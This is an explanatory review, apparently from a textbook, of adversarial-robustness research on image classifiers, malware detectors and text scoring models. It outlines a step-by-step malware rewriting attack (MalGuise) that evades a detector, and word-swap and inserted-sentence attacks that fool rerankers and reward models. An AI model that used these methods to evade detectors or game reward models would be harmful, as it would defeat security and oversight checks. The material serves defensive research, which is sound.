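Even small networks became accurate on the 19 edits they were trained on, but this accuracy carried over only partly to the held-out edits. Adding another edit to the training set raised accuracy on the held-out edits sharply when the new edit resembled one of them, and otherwise had little effect. One held-out edit combined two of the training edits, a change of perspective and pasting into another photograph, but training on either of them alone helped only slightly.

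Large models trained on none of the edits did better on the held-out edits than a mid-sized network trained on all 19 training edits. Adversarial training at a maximum-norm limit of 4/255 made models perform worse on the held-out edits. For a company that filters images, a larger general-purpose model would therefore have been a better choice than a model trained for norm-bounded robustness.

The benchmark probably understates the difficulty because its edits are fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could devise a new edit in response to a retrained model.

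### Architecture and pre-training

Many developers take a model that someone else trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 such models on six small datasets. The researchers adapted each model by adversarial training with a maximum-norm limit of 4/255, then tested it on clean images, synthetic corruptions, and attacks under three norm limits, two of which were not used in training.

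A large convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns everywhere in an image, had the highest accuracy, averaging about 66% over the six datasets and five tests. It had first been trained on ordinary labelled photographs. Networks built on attention, the mechanism behind most language models, did worse on average, but the study included none with more than about 90 million parameters.

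The ranking changed when adaptation was limited to five passes through the data or to the last layer. The best starting points were then models whose original training was already adversarial. When adaptation updated the whole network over fifty passes, the best combination of starting point and training method that used one of these models ranked ninth out of 80.

These results support the obfuscation benchmark's finding that general pre-training helps against unfamiliar changes, but they cover a narrower range of attacks. Changes that are small in one norm often have much in common with changes that are small in another, so a model that handles both may still fail on a warped or heavily edited image.

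### One malware detector, two attacks

The mismatch is clearest in malware detection, where the usual research attack and a practical one alter different things. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a detector that converts a Windows program into a picture and classifies it with an image network. To keep up with concept drift, they retrained the detector every month for five months on malware from March to May 2024 plus 500 labelled files from the current month. They tested each version on the following month's malware.

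The first attack knows the detector's parameters and uses gradients to change the picture's pixel values within a maximum-norm limit. It does not have to produce a program that matches the altered picture, so its success rate is not a rate for working malware. The second, called MalGuise, rewrites the program itself:

1. It finds a place where the program calls a function.
2. It redirects the call to new code at the end of the file. That code contains the original call and some instructions that do nothing, then returns to the original program.
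3. It asks the detector for a new confidence score.
4. It tries 40 variations, keeps the best and moves on to another call, up to six times.

The program still works, and the file grows by at most 5%. The attacker needs only the detector's score and the type of features it uses.

Li and colleagues trained separate versions of the detector against each attack. The table gives the share of malware that escaped under attack, the share of unaltered malware the detector caught, and the training time per month.

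| Training | Pixel changes, 2/255 | Pixel changes, 8/255 | Rewritten programs | Unaltered malware caught | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Pixel changes up to 2/255 | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten recent malware | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Rewritten old and recent malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

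Each defence worked only against the attack used in its training. Training on rewritten programs left the detector completely vulnerable to pixel changes. Six versions trained on pixel changes missed between 10.2% and 15.0% of rewritten programs, compared with 12.9% for the detector with no defence. These differences mean little because the rates varied so much from month to month.

Robustness to the first attack also depended on the limit used in training. The detector trained at 2/255 missed 75.9% of malware when the attack used 8/255. Training at 8/255 reduced this to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

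The two defences also needed different training data. Attacking the old malware as well as the recent samples during training was important against pixel changes. With only the recent samples attacked, 28.6% still escaped at 2/255. For the defence against rewriting, attacking the old malware gained less than two points but more than halved the detection rate. Li and colleagues suggest that a rewrite is specific to one program, so the detector learns little about new malware from old rewrites.

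The undefended detector's resistance to rewriting is surprising, since the same attack got more than 90% of samples past MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that rewriting alters only scattered parts of the image, which an image network tends to ignore. If so, representing programs as images gave more protection than adversarial training added.

To compare the versions fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions caught, which left between 54 and 541 samples for each month and alarm setting. These samples were the easiest to detect, so the attacks would probably succeed more often on malware that a detector only just catches.

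A company could run one detector of each kind and flag a file if either one does. Li and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. An attacker would have to fool both detectors at once, but two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless files could together flag up to 2%.

### Models that score text

The pattern is similar, though less absolute, for models that score text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which rate a language model's answers. One kind of attack swaps words or parts of words until an irrelevant passage ranks first or a bad answer outscores a good one. Another inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises.

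The table shows gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences. The number in brackets is the average number of edits the swaps needed, counting a failed attack as 512.

| Model | Training | Swaps succeed | Inserted sentences succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | No defence | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Swaps | 88.3% (178) | 21.8% |
| Reranker | Insertions | 100% (52) | 0.2% |
| Reward model | No defence | 95.3% (94) | 2.3% |
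| Reward model | Swaps | 68.3% (258) | 2.0% |
| Reward model | Insertions | 92.0% (142) | 0.03% |

For rerankers, training on one attack did not help against the other, and training on insertions made swaps slightly easier. For reward models, training on insertions helped somewhat against swaps, raising the number an attacker needed by about half, although most attacks still succeeded. Success rates look high throughout because the attacker could test 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, far more than many real systems would allow.

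### Training on several sets at once

One remedy is to train against more than one attack. Kang and colleagues attacked each training image in two ways and updated the model on whichever result had the higher loss. The set S then becomes the union of the two original sets, and each training step takes about twice the computation.

The two sets may favor different classifiers. In the earlier linear example, a classifier that must withstand both a maximum-norm limit and a limit on the sum of the changes should use the strong feature alone. An attacker under the second limit can then remove 10% of its margin, compared with 1% for a classifier designed for that limit only.

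On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that training against both maximum-norm and Euclidean-norm attacks barely helped, raising the best score against unforeseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9. Training against both maximum-norm attacks and warping never produced a model that resisted warping as well as one trained on moderate warping alone.

Combined training worked better for text. Tamber and colleagues mixed four kinds of training, choosing one kind of text edit at random for each passage to save computation. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded against their combined reward model 64.7% of the time, and inserted sentences succeeded 0.03% of the time. The model resisted both attacks at least as well as either specialist. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%, and the combined reranker improved slightly on its ordinary task.

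The combined reward models also remained robust when a language model was trained to maximise their scores. In two comparisons, an AI judge preferred answers from language models trained with the combined reward models to answers from those trained with an undefended reward model, by 46% to 40% and 46% to 43%.

Word swaps and inserted sentences may conflict less than two norm limits do. In either case, the remedy covers only attacks that the developer can generate. No model in the text study was robust to every attack, and substitutions proposed by a language model still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

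### Penalising movement in the features

A second remedy tries to make protection extend beyond S without naming the attacks there. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), divide a network into a part h that computes features and a part g that turns them into class scores. For a set of permitted inputs N(x) around each input x, they define the variation as

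V(h, N) = average over x of [max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖]

This is the furthest apart that an attacker can push the features of two permitted versions of the same input, averaged over inputs.

Suppose the developer trains on S, but the attacker can use a larger set T that contains S. Compare the worst input in T with the worst in S. Both lie in T, so on average their features are at most V(h, T) apart. If g changes its scores by at most σ per unit of movement in the features, and the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of movement in the scores, then

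loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

The developer cannot measure V(h, T) without knowing T. The argument therefore also assumes that some increasing function of V(h, S) is always at least as large as V(h, T) and shrinks to zero along with V(h, S). Reducing V(h, S) then lowers this upper bound on V(h, T). Dai and colleagues proved that such a function exists for norm limits when h is linear and does not flatten some directions far more than others. For a linear h, for instance, doubling the limit doubles the variation.

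Dai and colleagues have no proof for deep networks, so they measured variation in 315 saved versions of a network and found the lowest straight line through zero that lay on or above every point. Its slope was 1.72 from a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 to one of 16/255, and 16.12 from a Euclidean limit of 0.5 to a set that also allowed maximum-norm changes of 8/255. A bound with the steeper slope is unlikely to predict the actual loss, and they acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose.

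The training loss adds λ × V(h, S) to the usual loss on attacked pictures, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for one network. In the last column, the attacker can choose the best of several methods for each picture, including attacks with larger norm limits, warping and recolouring.

| Training set S | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Attacked within S | Within S or by warping | Any method |
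|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, 8/255 | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Maximum norm, 8/255 | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Euclidean norm, 0.5 | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Euclidean norm, 0.5 | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The penalty helped most against warping, which the proof does not cover, and left robustness within S about the same. In the first pair of rows, the final figure of 12.6% came with a drop of almost ten points in clean accuracy, and random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The penalty also slows training, because the program has to search for the two most distant feature vectors as well as the worst input.

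The results were better when S used the learned perceptual distance LPIPS instead of a norm. With a small perceptual limit, the penalty raised accuracy against an attacker who could choose among four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Doubling the perceptual limit without a penalty raised accuracy against the same attacks slightly more, to 27.8%, but reduced clean accuracy to 71.6%. The penalty also lowered accuracy under the standard maximum-norm attack from 38.8% to 31.4%.

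## Adversarial training when the data change naturally

Adversarial training might help with natural distribution shift in two ways. It might raise clean accuracy on the shifted data, which matters even if nobody attacks the model. The robust accuracy a developer measured on familiar data might also hold on the shifted data, which matters if attackers start from unfamiliar pictures. On photographs, adversarial training has usually lowered clean accuracy under shift, and models have kept only part of their robust accuracy.

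### Clean accuracy on shifted photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts. Four of these shifts used pictures other researchers collected separately from ImageNet. On these four, adversarial training and most other robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy on the shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

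Adversarially trained models looked better in the video test, which scores each model on the worst of several nearly identical frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another, which makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common image network, were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than the ordinary version on the worst frames of the two collections, respectively. Their accuracy fell less from the central frame to the worst one, but it started lower.

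ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet objects, was an exception. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than the ordinary model it was based on.

Training on much more data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were mostly small. On the second ImageNet collection, a model trained with 300 million extra pictures lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same pictures had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. Taori and colleagues also trained models on fractions of ImageNet, using as few as one thirty-second of the pictures in each class. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change, so the variety of the extra data may matter more than the amount.

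### Comparison with pre-training

A developer can prepare for distribution shift by pre-training on a large image collection instead of using adversarial training. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on 55 ImageNet models. Pre-training used 14 million pictures in about 21,000 classes, and adversarial training limited perturbations to 4/255 in the maximum norm. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. The last column is for an ordinary ResNet-101, an older network that matches the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet itself.

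| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | Ordinary | Pre-trained | Adversarially trained | Ordinary ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 83.8 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation, viewpoint | 26.3 | 30.5 | 16.5 | 19.1 |
| ImageNet-V | Viewpoints chosen by an attack method | 19.9 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 54.6 | 12.2 | 5.1 |
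| ImageNet-R | Art and other renderings | 51.3 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 38.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Artificial change of style | 21.5 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 38.2 | 48.8 | 43.6 | 26.4 |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds and viewpoints, and raised it on unfamiliar styles. Pre-training did better than adversarial training in every row. Part of the loss on ObjectNet reflects lower accuracy in general, because the ordinary ResNet-101 does almost as badly. The remaining 2.6 points suggest that adversarial training also made the network somewhat worse at handling this particular shift, although comparing one pair of different networks gives only a rough estimate.

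Liu and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness. The main exception was ViT, an attention-based network. For the mid-sized version, adversarial training raised the average score over ten test sets from 35.8 to 39.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples act as useful extra training data for ViT because it has few built-in assumptions about images. If so, other extra data should help too, and pre-training the same network raised its average to 51.9.

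A developer can also combine the methods by starting adversarial training from a pre-trained network. In one test, pre-training on the 14 million pictures sped up adversarial training but barely changed the final robust accuracy, which was 57.4% with pre-training and 57.3% without it. Starting from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, reduced robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%. These tests used ordinary and attacked ImageNet pictures, so they don't measure how much of pre-training's benefit under natural shift remains after adversarial training.

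### How a norm limit can favour spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, even though an attacker can manipulate those features. They study a linear model that predicts a number y from two groups of features. The core features determine y, apart from random noise, while the spurious features are merely correlated with the core ones.

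Their formula for the loss under attack takes three steps:

1. On an unaltered input, the model makes some error e. An attacker limited to ε can move the prediction by at most ε × N, where N is the dual norm of the weights from the earlier linear example.
2. The attacker moves the prediction in whichever direction makes the error larger, so the worst squared error is (|e| + εN)².
3. If e follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average of e² is s² and the average of |e| is about 0.8s. The average loss is therefore about

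s² + 1.6 × s × ε × N + ε² × N²

Ordinary training minimises only s². Adversarial training also penalises a large N, and the model can sometimes reduce N by moving weight from core features to spurious ones.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Let y equal the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without an attacker, a model that uses only the core feature has an average squared error of 0.01, while one that gives each feature a weight of 0.5 has an error of 0.035. Ordinary training would therefore produce the first model. The table gives the loss when an attacker has a limit of 0.5.

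| What the limit of 0.5 applies to | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the changes | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| The Euclidean length | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| The largest change | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| The largest change, with the spurious feature three times as large | 0.34 | 0.25 |

As in the earlier linear example, a limit on the sum or Euclidean length of the changes gives the attacker a budget to divide among the features. A model that uses both features forces the attacker to split this budget, which more than makes up for the model's less accurate predictions.

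A maximum-norm limit lets the attacker change both features by 0.5 as easily as one, so using the spurious feature gives the attacker a second way to mislead the model and doesn't protect it. The last row is an exception because the spurious feature is three times as large. The model can then use it with a third of the weight, so a change of 0.5 to that feature has only a third of the effect. Training under a maximum-norm limit therefore favours spurious features that are large relative to the change the attacker can make.

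If the correlation disappears after deployment and nobody attacks the model, the core-only model's error stays at 0.01, but the error of the model that uses both features rises from 0.035 to 0.51. The features that helped against the attacker make the model much worse under natural shift.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. When they limited the sum or the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the model's reliance on the spurious features grew with ε. Under a maximum-norm limit, it grew only when they enlarged the spurious features. The analysis assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as an object and its background often do. It also describes what the training objective favours with unlimited data, so a real network trained on a finite dataset may behave differently.

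### Backgrounds in photographs

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether this happens in image networks by comparing 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models with ordinary models on tests that separate objects from backgrounds. The adversarially trained models covered two sizes of ResNet, two norms and five perturbation limits for each norm.

In ImageNet-9, an object appears on a background from either another picture of the same class or a random picture. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a model relies on the background. Nine of the ten models trained under a Euclidean limit had a larger drop than the matching ordinary model, as did five of the ten trained under a maximum-norm limit. For one ResNet-50 trained with a large Euclidean limit, random backgrounds removed 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

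Waterbirds is a set of artificial pictures in which 95% of the training examples show land birds on land or water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on these pictures, then tested it on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten Euclidean models and six of the ten maximum-norm models lost more accuracy from the mismatch than the ordinary models did. The linear analysis predicts this difference between the norms.

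They also divided each model's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for adversarially trained models, although the corresponding ratio for synthetic corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact, stayed roughly constant. This evidence is weaker because the ratio does not fully correct for lower accuracy. In the earlier example of a shift that halves the odds of a correct answer, the ratio is 83% for a model with 80% accuracy but only 67% for a model with 50% accuracy. A less accurate model can therefore have a lower ratio even if it is no more sensitive to the shift.

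A third test added noise to different parts of a picture. Models trained under a Euclidean limit became relatively less sensitive to noise on the object as the limit grew. Maximum-norm models showed the same trend on a ten-class dataset but not on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that small changes can more easily make a background suggest a wrong class when there are 1,000 classes. Some maximum-norm models built on a wider ResNet relied on backgrounds less than the ordinary network did, which the theory does not explain.

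A spurious feature can also improve a model's robust accuracy. In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that those from half the classes were usually redder and the others usually greener. Ordinarily trained models withstood attacks on similarly tinted test pictures better when colour and class were more strongly linked. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, so an attacker limited to changes of 8/255, about 0.03, could remove only a small part of it. Someone who compared the models only by robust accuracy would have preferred the one that relied most on the tint.

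These findings may also explain the mixed results of Liu and colleagues. They found that adversarially trained networks rely more on coarse patterns and less on fine detail. Coarse patterns include an object's outline, which would help with sketches and paintings, but also large patches of grass or water, which would mislead a network when the object appears somewhere unusual.

### Why bird recordings gave a different result

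Adversarial training raised clean accuracy under a large natural shift in one study of bird sounds. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that mostly feature one clear bird call. They tested the networks on seven collections from microphones left outdoors, which also pick up background noise and overlapping calls. The networks receive each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is over time.

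The score is an average precision over bird species, with a maximum of 1. Adversarial training raised the mean score from 0.38 to 0.41 for a ConvNeXt-B network, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a version that compares each recording with learned examples. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, came on a collection with heavy noise and many overlapping calls. Scores barely improved on a collection where ordinary training already reached 0.68. Gains tended to be larger when the shift was larger, but seven collections are too few to establish this firmly.

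The choice of network does not explain the difference from photographs, because ConvNeXt-B lost accuracy on most of the shifted image sets. Heinrich and colleagues' training method is a more likely explanation. Besides altering the inputs, it alters the network's parameters in a harmful direction before each update, which favours networks that still perform well after small parameter changes. The ordinary networks in the comparison were trained without either alteration, so the study cannot separate their effects.

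A preliminary test suggests that the parameters mattered. Heinrich and colleagues tried a variant of adversarial training whose attack disrupts the network's internal features instead of raising its loss. It raised ConvNeXt-B's validation score from 0.47 to about 0.54 at every limit they tried on the size of the input change, from 0.001 to 0.2. Under that attack, a change of 0.001 hardly affects even an undefended network, so the adversarial inputs probably contributed little to the gain at that limit. Training with the standard attack on the loss scored slightly higher, 0.56 at a limit of 0.1, so the adversarial inputs may account for some of the improvement.

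Heinrich and colleagues chose a limit of 0.1 because it gave good clean performance on outdoor recordings from an eighth site, whereas image researchers usually adopt the limit of a robustness benchmark. The training worked better as a way to prevent overfitting than as a defence. Under a ten-step attack on the loss with a limit of 0.05, half the training limit, every network lost almost all of its performance.

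The bird study therefore supports trying adversarial training as one way to improve performance on shifted data, with the perturbation limit tuned on data like those the model will be used on. In both this study and the ViT result, the ordinary network generalised poorly. Pre-training helped ViT much more than adversarial training did, so a fair test of adversarial training should include a strong pre-trained model as well as an ordinary one.

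### Robust accuracy on shifted data

A model may keep much of its clean accuracy under shift but become easier to attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 models trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for this effect. The 23 shifts were 15 synthetic corruptions, each at five strengths, and four natural shifts for each dataset. On each shifted set, they attacked the models using the same norm and perturbation limit as in training. Separately, they attacked unshifted pictures in six ways that the models had not trained against, including larger changes, warping and recolouring.

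On average, robust accuracy fell under data shift by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained with a maximum-norm limit, 20 points for those trained with a Euclidean limit, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Unforeseen attacks reduced it by 18, 42 and 22 points for the same three groups. The table gives results in per cent for some of the CIFAR-10 models. Corruptions and natural shifts count equally in the shifted figures.

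| Model | Clean | Clean, shifted | Robust | Robust, shifted | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| AS, which combines two networks | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| HE | 85.1 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| FBF | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |
| CARD-Deck, designed for corruptions | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

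Under distribution shift, BDM, the most robust model on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, lost 17 points of clean accuracy and 26 points of robust accuracy. A company that measures robust accuracy on images like those in the training set could therefore greatly overestimate how well its model will withstand attacks after deployment.

Models with higher robust accuracy lose more points under shift, so Li and colleagues conclude that progress on the standard benchmark brings diminishing returns. But BDM kept a larger share of its robust accuracy under data shift than the much weaker FBF did (63% versus 58%), and its robust accuracy was still 19 points higher.

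Some models failed badly on particular shifts. HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy under one kind of random noise, compared with 9 for the average model. Its rank fell from 22nd on ordinary pictures to 57th when Li and colleagues combined data shifts and unforeseen attacks. HE rose from 70th to third because it withstood the unforeseen attacks unusually well.

CARD-Deck shows how separate the two kinds of robustness can be. It led a public ranking for synthetic corruptions and had the highest clean accuracy on shifted pictures in the table, but had almost no robust accuracy. A company choosing between CARD-Deck and BDM could use the earlier break-even calculation. On ordinary pictures, BDM loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy relative to CARD-Deck and gains 69.7 points under attack, so it is more accurate overall when attacks make up more than about 4.5% of inputs. On shifted pictures, it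 loses 7.5 points and gains 43.9, which raises the threshold to about 14.6%, so in this comparison natural shift makes the defence harder to justify even though the attackers have not changed.

### The linear trend and the predicted ceiling

For most of the data shifts, robust accuracy on ordinary pictures predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones, with a straight line accounting for more than 90% of the variation between models. OODRobustBench points out in its FAQ that models with higher clean accuracy often have lower robust accuracy, so a linear trend in clean accuracy did not imply one in robust accuracy. An earlier analysis on RobustBench had found such a trend in robust accuracy, but for only three shifts and 39 models.

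The trend was weaker for fog, contrast and some kinds of noise, and for harder natural shifts such as ImageNet-A. It mostly disappeared for attacks not defined by a norm limit. For CIFAR-10 models trained with a maximum-norm limit, robust accuracy within that limit predicted robustness to larger limits and other norms fairly well, but predicted almost nothing about robustness to warping.

Developers can use the trend to estimate robust accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust models gave the same answer on attacked pictures. Agreement on ordinary pictures predicted agreement on a newer version of CIFAR-10 with an R² of 0.99. Developers can measure agreement without knowing the right answers, and existing methods can use it to estimate accuracy.

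Li and colleagues also used all the models to extend the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary pictures, and they predict that it would have 66% on shifted ones. Two models from the table give a similar estimate. FBF has 43.3% robust accuracy on ordinary pictures and 25.3% on shifted ones, and BDM has 70.7% and 44.4%. BDM is therefore 27.4 points higher on ordinary pictures and 19.1 points higher on shifted ones, or about 0.7 points for each point. At that rate, a model with 100% on ordinary pictures would reach about 65% on shifted ones.

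For ImageNet, the predicted ceiling is only 43%. The ceiling is the line's value at 100%, so a later model can pass it only by lying well above the line. A model that follows the same trend will not pass it just by reaching higher robust accuracy on ordinary pictures, such as the 71.0% that Wang, Li and colleagues reached in 2024. The line for fog is especially flat, with each ten-point improvement on ordinary pictures bringing only about one point in fog.

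The ceiling is a useful warning about continuing with the same methods, but it is not a firm limit. The models that depart from the trend are mostly the better ones, so extending the line far beyond them is risky. The ceiling also depends on the scale of the axes. Miller and colleagues stretched the axes near 0% and 100% when they studied clean accuracy, and a rising straight line on such axes reaches 100% on both kinds of data together. Li and colleagues used ordinary axes, on which a line can stop at 43%. Both kinds of line could fit today's models about equally well and still give different predictions for a model that scores 100% on the original data.

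Several changes improved robust accuracy on shifted pictures, including extra training data, newer network designs and larger models. Most did so largely by improving robust accuracy in general. The penalty on movement in the features, described earlier, was a partial exception. For a small network, it raised robust accuracy under data shift by 1.2 points, from 30.2% to 31.4%, while slightly lowering robust accuracy on ordinary pictures. But it also reduced clean accuracy on the shifted pictures by 8.2 points, from 64.6% to 56.4%. Methods designed for corruptions offered almost no robustness to attack by themselves, and one attempt to combine such a method with adversarial training lowered robust accuracy under shift.

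### Training on a learned model of natural variation

If norm-bounded changes are a poor stand-in for snow or darkness, a developer can train on snow and darkness instead. Robey and colleagues keep the form of adversarial training but replace the norm ball with a program G(x, δ), which takes a picture x and a short list of numbers δ and returns the same scene under different conditions. For snow, one value of δ might produce a light dusting and another a blizzard. Training looks for parameters w that achieve

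min over w of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ of L(w; G(x, δ), y)]

Setting G(x, δ) = x + δ and limiting the norm of δ gives ordinary adversarial training. For rotation, G can be a known formula in which δ is the angle. Nobody has a formula for adding snow to a photograph, so Robey and colleagues learn G from examples.

Learning G requires one set of pictures without the change and another with it, such as road signs in clear weather and road signs in snow. The pictures need no labels, and the two sets need not show the same signs. MUNIT, an existing image-translation system, learns to split each picture into content and conditions, and to build a picture from the two. G then keeps the content of a picture without the change and varies the conditions, which are usually represented by eight numbers in the experiments.

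Robey and colleagues propose three ways to use G in training:

- Model-based robust training draws several random values of δ and trains on those that cause the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training uses gradients to search for a harmful δ.
- Model-based data augmentation draws several random values of δ and trains on all the resulting pictures.

All three methods also train on the original pictures. Searching with gradients was not consistently the best. On house numbers with a shift from low to high brightness, it reached 52.2% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for training on random draws. On road signs with a similar shift, it reached 64.8%, compared with 48.3% for random draws. Nobody chooses the weather to fool the model, so there is no strong reason to prefer training on the worst case over training on a varied sample.

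The clearest test used road signs with six levels of each change, from 0 to 5. Robey and colleagues learned G from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2, trained the classifier on labelled pictures at level 0, and tested it under more severe conditions. The two comparison methods also had labels for the level 2 pictures. The table gives accuracy at level 5.

| Change | Ordinary training | Norm-bounded adversarial training | Training with G |
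|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

Training with G beat the next-best method by about 8 to 17 points in every row. Norm-bounded adversarial training helped with haze but made the model worse in rain and when colours faded, which adds to the evidence that its effect on clean accuracy depends on the shift.

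On ImageNet, they learned G from ten classes and used it to train a classifier on fifty others. Accuracy rose from 26.9% to 53.0% under artificial brightness and from 16.3% to 36.0% under artificial frost. They also report large gains over AugMix, which mixes random edits of each picture, but this comparison is doubtful because AugMix scored 1.1% or less on three of the five corruptions, below the 2% expected from random guessing among fifty classes. Such low scores suggest a fault in how the AugMix model was trained or tested.

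### What the method needs to know beforehand

Before training, someone has to name the change and collect examples of it. The road-sign experiment relaxes this requirement slightly, since examples of moderate snow were enough to prepare the model for heavy snow. Robey and colleagues relax it further by chaining two versions of G, one for contrast and one for fog. Accuracy on pictures with both changes rose from 8.4% to 23.2%, although training included no pictures with both. The developer still had to know that contrast and fog were the relevant changes.

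They also tested whether G can be learned from a different dataset. For road signs in snow, ordinary training gave 52.0% accuracy. Training on random draws from G gave 62.2% when G had learned snow from ImageNet pictures, and 74.5% when it had learned snow from the road signs themselves. The ImageNet version therefore gave a little under half of the gain. That is useful to a company with no snowy pictures of its own, but the difference between the two results shows that a broad label such as "snow" does not fully describe a shift.

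Many natural shifts have no such label. The second ImageNet collection differs from the first in ways that its creators did not intend and that even a careful observer might struggle to identify. A hospital may not know how its new scanner's images differ until the scanner arrives. It could then learn G from the new images without labelling them, but it should compare this with labelling a few hundred of them and retraining on those.

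A learned G can also produce pictures that no longer match their labels, for example by covering a road sign with so much snow that nobody could read it. Large norm limits can cause the same problem, and a search for the highest loss would tend to favour such pictures. Before relying on G, a developer should have people check a sample of its output, particularly the pictures with the highest loss.
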